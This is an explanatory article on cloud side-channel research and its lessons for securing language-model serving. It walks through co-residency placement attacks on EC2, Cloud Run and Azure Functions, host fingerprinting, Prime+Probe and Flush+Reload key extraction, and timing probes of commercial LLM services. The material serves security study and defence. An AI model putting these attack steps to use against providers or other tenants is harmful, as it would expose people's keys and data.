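# What cloud side-channel research teaches about securing AI serving

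## Shared machines, caches and timing

In cloud computing, customers rent computing capacity over the internet and run their programs on machines owned by a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft. Customers who share infrastructure are called tenants. Two tenants on one machine cannot read each other's memory, but they share a processor, so one tenant's work can slow down or speed up the other's. That change in speed can be a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals information about a computation. Since 2009, researchers have shown that tenants can learn their neighbors' secrets this way, and providers have changed their hardware, software and scheduling in response.

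Services that run large language models also put many customers on the same machines, mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). Some but not all of the lessons from cloud research apply to them. Identifying which ones do starts with understanding what an attack on an ordinary shared server requires.

### Why tenants share a machine

Much of the capacity of cloud servers sits idle. *Coach* (2025), which drew on two weeks of records from over one million virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, traces the waste to three causes: some capacity is unsold, some cannot be sold because the server has run out of another resource (free memory is useless once every processor core is taken), and some is rented but unused. Packing more tenants onto each server recovers part of the loss. Brooker (2020) similarly writes in *Firecracker* that the economics of "serverless" products, which run customers' short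 programs on demand, require several customers' workloads to share hardware. AWS also rents out a cheaper class of virtual machine for which it can commit more processor time and memory than the server has, according to *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a chapter of its security documentation. Customers who don't want to share a server can reserve a whole one.

A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one host and keeps them apart, mainly by controlling addresses. When a program in a virtual machine uses a memory address, the processor translates it twice, first through tables that the tenant's operating system manages and then through tables that only the hypervisor can change. If no entry in a tenant's second set of tables leads to a neighbor's memory, the tenant has no address that reaches it. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a component of AWS's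 hypervisor built around controlling these second-stage tables. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs for this component. For the operations covered so far, these establish that one virtual machine's private state stays hidden from the others and that they cannot alter it.

In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) call memory protection a solved problem, citing an earlier proof about the contents of memory in seL4, a small operating-system kernel. They add that the approach behind that proof "has no concept of time" and so cannot support any claim about timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) offers a framework for proofs about timing on seL4, but only for systems whose parts are completely isolated from one another.

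The hardware that tenants still share depends on the product they rent. On AWS's standard virtual machines, each tenant has its own processor cores, and the small caches inside them, for as long as the machine runs. No two tenants share pages of memory. On some machine sizes, tenants do share the last-level cache, the largest processor cache, which usually serves many cores. On the cheaper class of virtual machine, tenants can take turns on one core, and AWS clears the core's internal state at each switch. Tenants on one server may also share the paths to memory, such as the memory bus.

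### One address in a cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor. It stores data in lines, which are 64-byte blocks on today's Intel and AMD processors. Each line can go only in one of a small group of slots, called a set.

Suppose a program reads the byte at physical address 1,000,010 on an Intel Skylake server processor. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) found this type of processor widespread in a Google cloud service. Each cache line holds 64 bytes. Dividing the address by 64 gives 15,625 with a remainder of 10, so the byte is in line 15,625, which covers addresses 1,000,000 to 1,000,063. The processor fetches the whole line even if the program needs only one byte. The last-level cache has up to 28 slices, each with 2,048 sets. Dividing 15,625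 by 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1,289, so the line belongs in set 1,289. A hash of the address determines the slice.

Each set in a slice holds 11 lines. The lines that follow at intervals of 131,072 bytes (2,048 sets times 64 bytes) also belong in set 1,289, and those that the hash sends to the same slice compete for the same 11 slots. When a twelfth line arrives, the cache evicts one of the others, regardless of which tenant owns which line.

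If the requested line is in the cache, the access is a hit. Otherwise it is a miss, and the processor must fetch the data from a slower cache or from main memory, which can take much longer. Chips and Cheese's *A Look into Intel Xeon 6's Memory Subsystem* measured a newer Intel server processor that AWS rents out. A hit took 5 clock cycles in the first-level cache, 16 in the second level, and about 130, or 33 nanoseconds, in the last level. Fetching from the nearest main memory took roughly 131 nanoseconds, or about 510 cycles at the processor's top speed of 3.9 GHz.

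### From a timed access to one bit

A program can determine which of these happened by reading a clock, accessing an address, reading the clock again and comparing the difference with a threshold. On the processor just described, a threshold of 300 cycles would separate last-level hits from trips to main memory. A single threshold gives one bit, fast or slow, and additional thresholds distinguish more outcomes. *EXAM* (2025), a study of Apple's M1 chip, uses thresholds of 160 and 300 ticks of a software clock to sort accesses into hits in the processor's own caches, hits in a further cache that it shares with the graphics unit, and misses.

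To learn about a neighbor's accesses rather than its own, the program must put the cache into a known state, let the victim run, and then take the measurement. *PhotoFinish* (Hornetz, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cache attack in these three phases. The best-known versions are Prime+Probe, in which the attacker fills a cache set and later checks whether the victim displaced anything, and Flush+Reload, in which the attacker evicts a line that both parties share and later checks whether the victim brought it back.

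Suppose the victim's encryption code reads from a table of 16 entries, each one cache line long, and four bits of the key decide which entry it reads. The 16 lines fall into 16 neighboring cache sets. An attacker who watches all 16 sets gets a fast or slow timing for each. The one set that has changed reveals which entry the code read, so the attacker learns four bits of the key without reading any of the victim's memory.

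### Five conditions for an attack

An attack through a side channel needs all of the following, and a defense works by taking at least one of them away:

1. a shared resource whose state or speed the victim's work changes;
2. a way for the attacker to get beside the victim, where that change has an effect;
3. victim behavior that depends on a secret;
4. a clock, or some other way to observe the effect;
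5. enough repetitions to beat the noise.

*Lord of the Ring(s)* (2021) distinguishes shared-resource channels that arise from limited storage, such as caches, from those that arise from limited bandwidth, such as the memory bus. Traces of the victim's activity stay in a cache after the victim has stopped, while a busy memory bus slows the attacker only while the victim is using it. Wiping a core's caches between tenants therefore removes the traces left there, but it doesn't prevent leaks between tenants who use the same bus at the same time.

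A side-channel attacker in the cloud usually needs co-residency, meaning that two tenants' workloads run on the same physical machine. Zhao and colleagues list this as the first step in a cloud cache attack, and their attacker is an ordinary customer with no special privileges. If the signal is a server's response time, however, the attacker needs only a network connection, and Heiser and colleagues note that such signals may be exploitable over intercontinental distances.

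AWS illustrates how running time can depend on a secret with a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. The longer it takes, the more leading characters are right. A password of eight lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities, but an attacker who can read the timing perfectly can find each letter separately, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. If the program always compares all eight characters and takes the same time whatever they are, the attacker learns nothing from the timing, however precisely they measure it.

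The clock is harder to take away than it looks. Web browsers deliberately make their timers coarse, and Hornetz and colleagues built an attack that reads no timer at all. It runs two threads, parallel strands of one program, in a race. One performs the memory access in question and the other a reference operation of known length. Each then writes its own number to the same location, and the number that remains belongs to whichever finished last. The race separates a fast access from a slow one as long as

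fast access < start-up delay + reference operation < slow access,

where the start-up delay is the time the starting signal takes to reach the second thread. A variant with an adjustable delay in the first thread told first-level cache hits from main-memory accesses on all 38 processors tested. Coarse timers are thus a weak defense against an attacker who can run two threads with shared memory.

Other programs running on the same machine add noise to an attacker's measurements. On Google's Cloud Run service, Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 11.5 background accesses per millisecond to each last-level cache set, compared with 0.29 on a quiet laboratory machine. The attacker can mistake any of these accesses for the victim's. When the errors are random, accuracy improves quickly with repetition. If one measurement correctly identifies which of two equally likely cases occurred 60% of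 the time, a majority vote over 101 independent measurements is right about 98% of the time. Repetition does not help if the timer is so coarse that both cases always give the same reading. The attacker must then make the timing difference larger.

Success rates therefore mean little without the conditions under which they were measured. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle et al., 2026) reviews 83 papers from 2014 to 2024 on attacks of this kind and warns against comparing results from a controlled laboratory with results from a cloud. Small changes in the target system can alter the outcome significantly.

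### How a language-model service works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes the usual structure of a large service. A gateway receives each user's request and passes it to one of many instances, which are running copies of the model. Each instance has its own queue of waiting requests and usually runs across several GPUs.

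The instance works in two phases. During prefill it processes the prompt, many tokens at once, and produces the first token of the answer. During decode it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) notes that arithmetic speed typically limits prefill, while memory speed typically limits decode. *GAUSS* (2026) explains that decode has this limit because each step reads the entire model from memory to produce a single token. If the instance serves a hundred requests in the same step, it reads the model once for all of them. Operators therefore have at least as much reason to share machines among users as they do in the ordinary cloud. Serving engines batch requests from many users, and after each step finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join.

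For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it needs again for all later tokens. The instance stores them in the KV cache, which software manages in GPU memory and which doesn't use the sets and lines described above. The cache grows with the number of tokens, the number of layers and the width of the model. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 that stores every number in full, at two bytes each, needs about 2.6 megabytes per token. *LLMRunner* (2026) reports that the total across many requests can reach tens of gigabytes. Many services also use prefix caching, which keeps the keys and values after a request ends and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text.

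What a user notices first is the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. Sun and Xiao break it down as

time to first token = gateway time + queueing time + execution time,

where gateway time includes the trip across the network. Other users' requests can lengthen the queueing time, and because all requests in a batch start and finish each step together, they can lengthen the execution time too.

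### Sending prompts and running code

In most cloud research, the attacker is a tenant who runs code, chooses which addresses to access and when, and times each access in nanoseconds. Most customers of a language-model service can do none of this. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) models the attacker as a legitimate user who can send any request and time the first token to the millisecond, but cannot reach GPU memory or the operating system's timers. According to *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), clients also control when they send and cancel requests, but the serving engine decides which requests run together.

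On the server processor measured above, a last-level cache hit is about 100 nanoseconds faster than an access to main memory. A clock that resolves one millisecond is ten thousand times too coarse to detect that, so a user who can only send prompts cannot realistically observe single cache lines. Such a user can measure differences of many milliseconds, though, and a service creates them whenever it skips the prefill of a long prompt because the results are already in the KV cache. A company that rents its servers from a cloud may also share hardware with other customers who run code, and restricting its own users to prompts does not protect against them.

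Sun and Xiao tested whether prompt-only users can observe one another's work on the commercial interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using one smaller model from each. They sent either a very long prompt or one of 64 tokens, and tried to tell which it was from response times. The delay of the request itself revealed the answer, with an estimated advantage between 0.79 and nearly 1. The delay of a short second request, sent just after the first, showed nothing beyond measurement noise, with upper bounds on the advantage of 0.019 to 0.037. In laboratory deployments, by contrast, the delay of a request waiting behind another has revealed how much work the earlier one took. The likely explanation is that a large service spreads its requests over many instances, so two requests sent together seldom have to wait for each other. A prompt-only user of these services therefore shares hardware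 with strangers but has trouble getting a request onto the same instance as a particular person's.

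## How attackers get onto a victim's machine

Cloud providers use a scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines, to pick the server for each virtual machine, and they don't tell the tenant which server it is. A data center can hold tens of thousands of servers, so an attacker whose virtual machine was placed at random would rarely land beside a particular victim. But schedulers follow patterns, and researchers with ordinary accounts have repeatedly worked out enough of them to get a virtual machine onto a chosen victim's server for a few dollars.

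### Amazon EC2 in 2009

In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) made the first study of the problem on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. They had no inside knowledge of the service, and they rented most of the victim machines themselves.

The researchers began by mapping Amazon's internal addresses. The American part of EC2 then had three zones, each with its own power and network connections, and offered virtual machines in five sizes, called instance types. Every virtual machine had a public address for the internet and an internal one for traffic inside the cloud. They launched 20 virtual machines in each of the 15 combinations of zone and size and noted the internal addresses. Each zone used its own ranges, and no address went to machines of two different sizes. With data from about 4,500 launches, they could assign a single zone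 and size to 723 of 869 blocks of addresses.

When a customer queried Amazon's name service from inside the cloud, it translated a website's public address into its internal one. An attacker could look up the internal address on the map to find the victim's zone and instance size, then request the same ones. This ruled out up to 14 of the 15 combinations of zone and size.

The next step was to time the launch, because EC2 often put virtual machines on the same host when different customers started them at about the same time. An attacker could wait for a website to restart, or send it so much traffic that it added servers automatically, and then launch many virtual machines at once.

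Finally, the attacker had to find out whether any of their virtual machines shared a host with the victim's. All traffic to and from a virtual machine passed through Dom0, a privileged virtual machine that managed the host. The attacker could find the address of the victim's Dom0 by tracing the network route to the victim. If it matched the address of the attacker's own Dom0, the two machines shared a host. The check took at most two packets.

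To confirm that the check was reliable, the researchers used a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs signal to each other through a shared resource. One virtual machine read heavily from the disk to send a 1 and stayed idle to send a 0, while the other timed its own disk reads. They sent a five-bit message in each direction between 31 pairs of virtual machines with matching Dom0 addresses. The message arrived intact in 60 of 62 attempts and had one wrong bit in each of the other two.

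In each of 30 trials, Ristenpart and colleagues launched 20 attacking virtual machines within five minutes of a single victim's launch. At least one shared the victim's physical machine in 12 trials, or 40%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%. A small virtual machine cost 10 cents an hour, so each attempt cost about two dollars. Waiting as long as two days after the victim's launch did not lower the success rate.

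Launching without regard to the victim's timing worked much less well. Over 18 days, 1,785 of the attacker's virtual machines landed on the same hosts as 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4%. The attacker's machines landed on only 78 different hosts, because EC2 also tended to reuse a host that a previous virtual machine had just left.

### What random placement would give

To see how much the scheduler's patterns helped, compare these results with pure chance. Suppose a provider has N hosts and places every virtual machine on one of them at random. The attacker occupies a of the hosts, and the victim runs v virtual machines. Each of these misses the attacker with probability 1 − a/N. If the scheduler places them independently, they all miss with probability (1 − a/N)^v, so

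chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − a/N)^v.

If an attacker is on 20 of a provider's 1,000 hosts, a victim with one virtual machine has a 2% chance of sharing a host with the attacker. A victim with 20 virtual machines has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20). If the provider has 50,000 hosts and the attacker is still on 20, the second victim's chance falls to 0.8%.

The 2009 test had one victim virtual machine (v = 1). The attacker's 20 virtual machines occupied 20 hosts, since EC2 never put two from one account on the same host. Random placement would have succeeded with probability 20/N, where N is the number of hosts in the zone. The map showed 1,686 web servers of the small size in one zone, and a host held at most eight of them, so that zone had at least 211 such hosts. Random placement there would succeed at most 9.5% of the time. It would match the measured 40% only if the zone had 50 hosts.

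### After the providers changed their networks

By 2015 both the map and the Dom0 check had stopped working. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) attributes this partly to the 2009 disclosure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had introduced virtual private clouds, networks in which each customer sees only its own internal addresses. Traffic between customers had to use public addresses, and virtual machines on the same host no longer exchanged messages noticeably faster than those on different hosts.

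In *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud*, Xu, Wang and Wu found further changes on EC2. Amazon had hidden Dom0 and parts of the network route, and it sometimes put virtual machines of different sizes on one host. Launching at the same time as the victim no longer helped attackers much. The pool of hosts had also grown. The 2009 launches had reached 78 hosts for small virtual machines, and Xu and colleagues counted at least 59 racks of such hosts.

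Once the network checks were gone, Varadarajan and colleagues used the memory bus to detect whether two virtual machines shared a host. Certain instructions must update memory in one indivisible step. If the data straddles two cache lines, the processor may lock the bus during the update, and every other virtual machine on the host has to wait. In the laboratory, a program that kept locking the bus made a neighbor's memory accesses at least 3.4 times slower. An attacker can also use this slowdown to detect a victim who does not cooperate. On EC2, the average response time of a website with three web servers rose from 4.66 to 10.6 milliseconds when a neighbor of one of the servers locked the bus. With nine servers sharing the site's traffic, the difference was too small to use.

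Between December 2014 and February 2015, the researchers launched virtual machines on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Microsoft Azure from two of their own accounts, one acting as the attacker and the other as the victim. They compared the results with random placement over 1,000 hosts. This gave a high estimate of the attacker's chance of sharing a host with the victim at random, since the smallest data centers Amazon had described held 50,000 servers.

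| Cloud and time of the attacker's launch | Attacker's and victim's virtual machines | Chance under random placement | Share of runs with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, right after the victim | 10 and 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| EC2 and Google, smaller data centers, after a delay | 10 and 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| EC2, 5 minutes after the victim | 20 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| EC2, about 4 hours after the victim | 20 and 20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
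| EC2, at the same moment | 20 and 20 | 0.33 | 0 |

Each measured rate comes from at most nine runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but they are far from what random placement would give. Random placement would give a rate of 0.88 with about 200 hosts. A scheduler's patterns can also work against an attacker. In the last row, EC2 apparently never put two virtual machines on the same host if they were launched at the same moment.

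A run cost between 14 cents and about $8. If placement had been random, an attacker would have needed 688 virtual machines instead of ten to be nearly certain of a match, which would have cost about $114 more. On Heroku, a platform that runs customers' web applications, the researchers achieved co-residency in six of ten attempts for free.

Xu and colleagues needed 300 to 400 launches to reach a chosen target on EC2, compared with about 50 per success at the 2009 rate, and they gave up on two targets after more than 1,000 launches each. Targets inside private networks were even harder to reach. The researchers first had to infer the target's zone and size from network delays, and they got both right 78% of the time. They reached 18 of 40 such targets, in some cases after more than 1,000 launches over many hours.

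In the first study, launching 20 virtual machines from each of two accounts usually produced a match. In the second, it took five to eight rounds of that size. The second team launched from both accounts simultaneously, which the first team had found never worked on EC2. Timing cannot fully explain the gap, because the second team also tried delays of up to four hours and saw little difference. Placement more likely depended on the product. Varadarajan and colleagues rented a newer type of virtual machine inside private networks, whereas most of the other team's measurements used older types outside them. A customer therefore cannot infer the risk on one product from a measurement on another, even within the same cloud.

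### Google Cloud Run

Serverless products remove most of the choices that the earlier attacks relied on. The customer uploads a program, and the provider decides when and where to start copies of it. Each copy runs in a container, a lightweight enclosure that separates it from other programs. In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) studied placement on one such product, Google Cloud Run.

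They first needed a way to recognize a host. Intel and AMD processors have a counter that starts at zero when the machine boots and then rises at a constant rate. In Cloud Run's default environment, any program can read it. A host's boot time follows from

boot time = current time − counter reading / counter frequency.

If the counter stands at 1,728 trillion and rises two billion times a second, the machine has been running for 864,000 seconds, or ten days. Few machines boot in the same second, so the boot time and processor model together form a fingerprint that identifies the host. In 14 of 15 tests with 800 containers each, these fingerprints sorted the containers by host without error. The counter's true frequency differs slightly from the advertised one, so the calculated boot time drifts, and about a tenth of the fingerprints change within two days.

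Cloud Run's newer environment uses virtual machines and hides the counter's starting point. A program can still learn the counter's exact frequency, which varies a little from host to host. On average, two hosts share the same frequency, so it identifies a host less precisely.

Finding which of 800 containers share a machine by running a covert-channel test on every pair would require 319,600 tests, take nearly nine hours and cost about $645. Zhao and colleagues instead sorted the containers by fingerprint and tested each group together. All members of a group used the processor's random number generator at once, and each measured whether the others slowed it down. Finally, they checked for containers on the same machine that the fingerprints had wrongly separated. The procedure took one or two minutes and cost $1 to $3.

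With these tools, the researchers found that Cloud Run spread 800 containers they launched across 75 hosts, usually 10 or 11 to a host. The same account got nearly the same hosts each time, while other accounts got different ones. An attacker who ignores this pattern has to rely on their usual hosts happening to overlap with the victim's. The researchers tried 4,800 containers against two victim accounts in each of three data centers. In four of the six cases, they shared a host with none of the victim's containers. In the other two, they shared hosts with 81% and 100% of them. The 2015 study of three clouds used only one victim account per provider, so chance overlap may have affected its results too.

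Cloud Run spreads a program over additional hosts when it meets heavy demand several times within about half an hour. The researchers created such demand for six programs of their own, which put them on the same host as at least one victim container in every experiment. On average they reached 61% to 100% of the victim's containers, depending on the account and the data center, at a cost of $23 to $27 per data center. In the newer environment, the averages ranged from 41% to 97%.

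These numbers are also higher than random placement would produce. In one data center, the attacker occupied about 59% of the hosts, so random placement would have put about 59% of a victim's containers on hosts shared with the attacker. The measured shares were 98% and nearly 100%. The scheduler had concentrated the victims' containers on hosts that it also used to meet the attacker's extra demand.

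The attacking account already had a high usage limit. A new account may be restricted to ten containers per program, and raising the limit can take months of regular use. Google classified the findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team. Sharing a machine with a victim doesn't reveal secrets by itself, but the same group used it as the first step in a cache attack on Cloud Run.

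### Azure Functions

In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) applied the boot-time fingerprint to Azure Functions, Microsoft's serverless product, to develop a general method for learning a scheduler's placement patterns. An attacker calls one program repeatedly, then alternates between two identical programs, then calls programs that differ in one respect, such as the software packages they need. The order in which host fingerprints appear shows whether the scheduler reuses hosts, spreads busy programs out, or groups similar programs together.

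Azure ran a program on at most four hosts, even under heavy demand, so an attacker could not cover much of the data center by stressing a single program. But it placed separate applications from one account on different hosts, so the researchers created 64 applications and sent bursts of requests to all of them. These reached 230 hosts on average. In each of five runs, at least one application shared a host with a victim program that the researchers ran from a second account. The Azure experiments cost less than $25 in total.

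Five successes in five runs show that the attack is practical and cheap, but not that it almost always works. An attack that works 55% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time. Microsoft did not classify the finding as a vulnerability and replied that it already had defenses against side channels. Those defenses address what an attacker can learn after reaching the victim's host, while Shao and colleagues studied only how to get there.

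### Making co-residency harder

One defense is to hide the signs that attackers use to recognize a host. Private networks hid addresses, and providers could also disguise the processor's counter. According to Zhao and colleagues, current Intel and AMD processors can disguise both the counter's value and its frequency for virtual machines with no extra overhead. For containers without a virtual machine, the operating system would have to intercept every reading, which would slow down databases and other programs that check the time often. The history of EC2 suggests that hiding these signs delays attackers but doesn't stop them. Researchers replaced the Dom0 check with one that used the memory bus, and Ristenpart and colleagues had already shown that changes in cache load could reveal a neighbor without any network information.

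Random placement removes the patterns, but it does not stop an attacker who can afford many machines. In the example with 1,000 hosts and a victim with 20 virtual machines, occupying 100 hosts instead of 20 raises the chance of sharing a host with the victim from 33% to 88%. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, calls from a single attacker reached 981 of 1,000 randomly assigned servers, and they conclude that fully random scheduling is unsafe. It is also slow, because a program starts faster on a host that has run it recently. But when a simulated scheduler instead grouped programs by the packages they needed, an attacker who knew the victim's packages reached the right host almost every time.

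A provider can also limit how many tenants share a host. If the limit is five, a victim on a single host has at most four neighbors, however many machines an attacker rents. To improve the odds, the attacker must open more accounts, which a provider can restrict more easily than it can ration machines. The drawback is that capacity goes unused when a host reaches its tenant limit but still has room for more work. In *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds* (2014), Azar, Kamara and colleagues proposed a formal model for designing placement rules that resist co-residency while still letting tenants share hosts. Varadarajan and colleagues doubted whether such rules would fit with providers' goals for speed and reliability.

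Shao and colleagues propose a less strict version called Double-Dip. When a program needs a host, the scheduler first looks for one that has enough room and is already running the same customer's work. If there is none, it picks the host with enough room that has the fewest customers. This keeps each customer's work together and limits sharing between customers as far as the available space allows.

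In a simulation of 100 hosts, attackers with five accounts had a success rate of 5.6% under Double-Dip and 49.5% under a scheduler modeled on Cloud Run's. With 20 accounts, the rates were 20% and 100%, respectively. In a separate test on a cluster of 50 machines, the share of programs that started on a host that had run them before differed by only 0.39% between the two schedulers under the heaviest load.

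These results are promising but limited. The attack figures come entirely from simulation, and an attacker with 50 accounts still succeeded 31% of the time. Each simulated host could hold up to 1,024 programs, which left ample room to keep customers apart. A commercial service with far more customers than hosts would have less room to do this. The rule is also predictable because it sends each new customer to the host with the fewest other customers, which may be the victim's.

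A dedicated host serves only one customer, so no stranger can share the machine. Ristenpart and colleagues called this the only foolproof solution in 2009, and Amazon and Microsoft both sell it. Shao and colleagues compared prices for a service that handles 30 million requests a year, each using one processor core for 200 milliseconds. On AWS, the cheapest dedicated host cost $323 a month, compared with $17 for the serverless product. On Azure, the prices were $444 and $33.

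Those ratios of 19 and 13 apply to a small customer. The example service keeps a single core busy for only 19% of the year, so a dedicated host would sit almost entirely idle, but a sudden burst of requests could still exceed its capacity. Ristenpart and colleagues point out that a customer that packs its virtual machines efficiently need never waste more than one host for each size of virtual machine it uses. A large company that already fills 100 hosts with one size would therefore need at most one more, an increase of 1%.

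## Reading a neighbor's activity through the processor cache

An attacker who shares a host with the victim still needs a way to learn the victim's secrets, and the processor cache can provide one. Many programs use a secret to decide which memory to read or which instructions to run next, and these choices leave traces in the cache. Researchers first used those traces to steal cryptographic keys from other programs on the same computer, then from neighboring virtual machines in the laboratory, and finally from programs on commercial clouds.

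### Prime+Probe on AES tables

*Cache Attacks and Countermeasures* (Osvik, Shamir and Tromer, 2006) introduced Prime+Probe with an attack on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting large amounts of data. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) gives the full account.

The common form of AES mixes 16 bytes of a message with a 16-byte key over ten rounds. Fast software versions do much of this work in advance and store the results in tables. Each of the four main tables has 256 entries of four bytes, so it takes up 1,024 bytes, or 16 cache lines with 16 entries each. In the first round, the program looks up the entry at

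index = message byte XOR key byte,

where XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The cache shows which line the program read but not which of the 16 entries on it, so an attacker can learn only the first four bits of the index. If the message byte starts with 0011 and the program reads line 0110, the key byte must start with 0101.

The attack has three steps:

1. **Prime.** The attacker reads enough of their own data to fill every slot in the cache sets where the tables belong.
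2. **Wait.** The victim encrypts a message. Each table line it loads pushes one of the attacker's lines out of the cache.
3. **Probe.** The attacker reads their own data again and times each set. A slow set has lost a line, so the victim has probably used it. Reading the data also refills the sets for the next measurement.

One encryption looks up 36 entries in each main table, and the attacker probes only after the last of them. They therefore see a jumble of used lines and have to work by elimination. For each of the 16 possible values of the first four key bits, they calculate which line the first round would have read. If the value is correct, the program always used that line. If it is wrong, the program may still have used the line in one of the other 35 lookups, but it left the line alone with probability

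(15/16)^35 ≈ 0.10.

With perfect measurements, each encryption therefore has a 10% chance of ruling out a wrong value. After 50 encryptions, a wrong value has only a 0.4% chance of surviving. The same measurements work for all 16 key bytes, so the first round reveals 64 of the key's 128 bits. The attacker finds the other 64 in the same way from the second round. Each lookup there depends on several key bytes, and the attacker has to test 65,536 combinations at a time.

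Osvik, Shamir and Tromer recovered a full key from 300 encryptions on an AMD Athlon 64 processor, using 13 milliseconds of measurements. They needed 16,000 encryptions on a Pentium 4E, whose timings varied more. They also attacked the disk encryption built into Linux from an ordinary user's account. That attack took 800 writes to a file, 65 milliseconds of measurements and three seconds of analysis.

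The attack was so fast partly because the attacker timed their own simple reads. A competing method timed the victim's whole encryption, including everything else the operating system did during it. When Tromer and colleagues tried the competing method on the same encrypted disk, they found no signal after ten hours.

### Keys that leak through code

Instructions pass through the cache too, so an attacker can learn which parts of a program the victim runs. RSA and ElGamal, two public-key encryption systems, decrypt a message by raising a number b to a secret power e and keeping the remainder after division by a third number. The exponent e is hundreds or thousands of bits long, so multiplying by b repeatedly would take far too long.

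A method called square-and-multiply goes through the bits of e from left to right, starting with the number 1. For every bit, it squares the current result. If the bit is 1, it also multiplies the result by b. After each of these operations it reduces the result to a remainder. For e = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the result after each bit is b, b³, b⁶ and b¹³. Leaving out the reductions, the program's operations are

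square, multiply, square, multiply, square, square, multiply.

Anyone who sees this sequence can read the exponent from it. A square followed by a multiply is a 1, and a square followed by another square is a 0.

*Cross-VM Side Channels and Their Use to Extract Private Keys* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2012) describes the first theft of a cryptographic key by one virtual machine from another, using this leak. The victim was decrypting ElGamal messages with GnuPG, a popular encryption program, on a laboratory machine running the Xen hypervisor. The researchers used Prime+Probe on the first-level instruction cache, which belongs to a single core, so attacker and victim had to take turns on that core. Xen normally switched between virtual machines every 30 milliseconds. The exponentiation used in decryption had hundreds of steps but took only about 200 milliseconds, so the attacker would have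 had time for fewer than ten measurements. But Xen gave priority to a virtual processor that had just received an interrupt, so the attacker used one of its two virtual processors to keep interrupting the other, which then regained the core often enough for the attack to work.

The measurements were still noisy because the hypervisor left its own traces in the cache and the victim kept moving to other cores. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to label each measurement as a square, a multiply or a reduction, and corrected its mistakes with a model of which sequences the program could produce. They then joined the fragments much as biologists assemble DNA sequences. A few hours of observation narrowed the 457-bit exponent to fewer than 10,000 candidates, few enough to try them all. The attack depended on a shared core, so a provider could block it by giving each tenant separate cores.

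### Flush+Reload

*FLUSH+RELOAD* (Yarom and Falkner, 2014) presented an attack that works between cores and makes far fewer errors. The attacker and victim must share a page of physical memory, such as one holding part of the same program file. Intel processors have an instruction that removes a given line from all of the processor's caches, and any program may use it on memory it can read. The attacker flushes a line of the shared page, waits briefly, then reads the line and times how long it takes. A fast read means another program has used that exact line in the meantime.

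The victim was again GnuPG, this time using RSA. The attacker watched three lines of its code, one each from the squaring, multiplying and reducing routines. On the test machine, reading a line from the first-level cache took 44 cycles, and over 98% of reads from main memory took 270 to 290 cycles. The researchers set the threshold at 120 cycles because a line the victim had loaded would come from the last-level cache, which is slower than the first-level cache.

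The following trace is invented and assumes that each operation takes one time slot. The numbers are reload times in cycles.

| Time slot | Squaring code | Multiplying code | Reducing code | Victim's operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **62** | 281 | 277 | Square |
| 2 | 279 | 284 | **60** | Reduce |
| 3 | 276 | **61** | 280 | Multiply |
| 4 | 282 | 278 | **63** | Reduce |
| 5 | **59** | 283 | 275 | Square |
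| 6 | 280 | 277 | **62** | Reduce |
| 7 | **61** | 279 | 284 | Square |
| 8 | 278 | 282 | **60** | Reduce |
| 9 | 281 | **64** | 276 | Multiply |
| 10 | 277 | 280 | **61** | Reduce |

The victim squares and multiplies in slots 1 to 4, so the first bit is 1. In slots 5 and 6 it squares and reduces, then goes straight to the next square, so the second bit is 0. Slots 7 to 10 show another 1, so the bits are 101.

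In the real recordings, each slot lasted 2,500 cycles and most operations took several slots. A 0 took four or five slots and a 1 took nine or ten. From one stretch of 96 slots, the researchers read the 13 bits 0110011010011. Some errors came from other activity on the machine, which made the attacker miss slots. Others occurred because the processor sometimes predicted that a bit would be 0 and loaded the squaring code before the bit's value was available.

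Yarom and Falkner recovered an average of 98.7% of the key bits by watching a single signature or decryption when both programs ran on one operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines. The worst cases were 95% and 90%. A 3.3% error rate leaves about 67 wrong bits in a 2,048-bit key, too many to fix by guessing. But the errors fell in different places each time. When the researchers combined random pairs of the virtual-machine recordings, at most one wrong bit remained, so two signatures were enough to recover the key.

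The machines were otherwise idle, and the researchers kept both programs on the same processor. A busy server would have added noise. If several copies of GnuPG had been running at once from the same shared page, the attacker could not have told them apart.

### Why clouds stopped merging identical pages

Page deduplication let tenants in separate virtual machines share memory. The hypervisor searches for pages with identical contents, keeps one copy and directs all the virtual machines to it. If one of them tries to change the page, it first gets a private copy, so no tenant can alter another's data. But the virtual machines still share the cache lines that hold the common copy. An attacker could load the same version of GnuPG as the victim, wait for the hypervisor to merge the two copies, and start flushing those lines from the cache.

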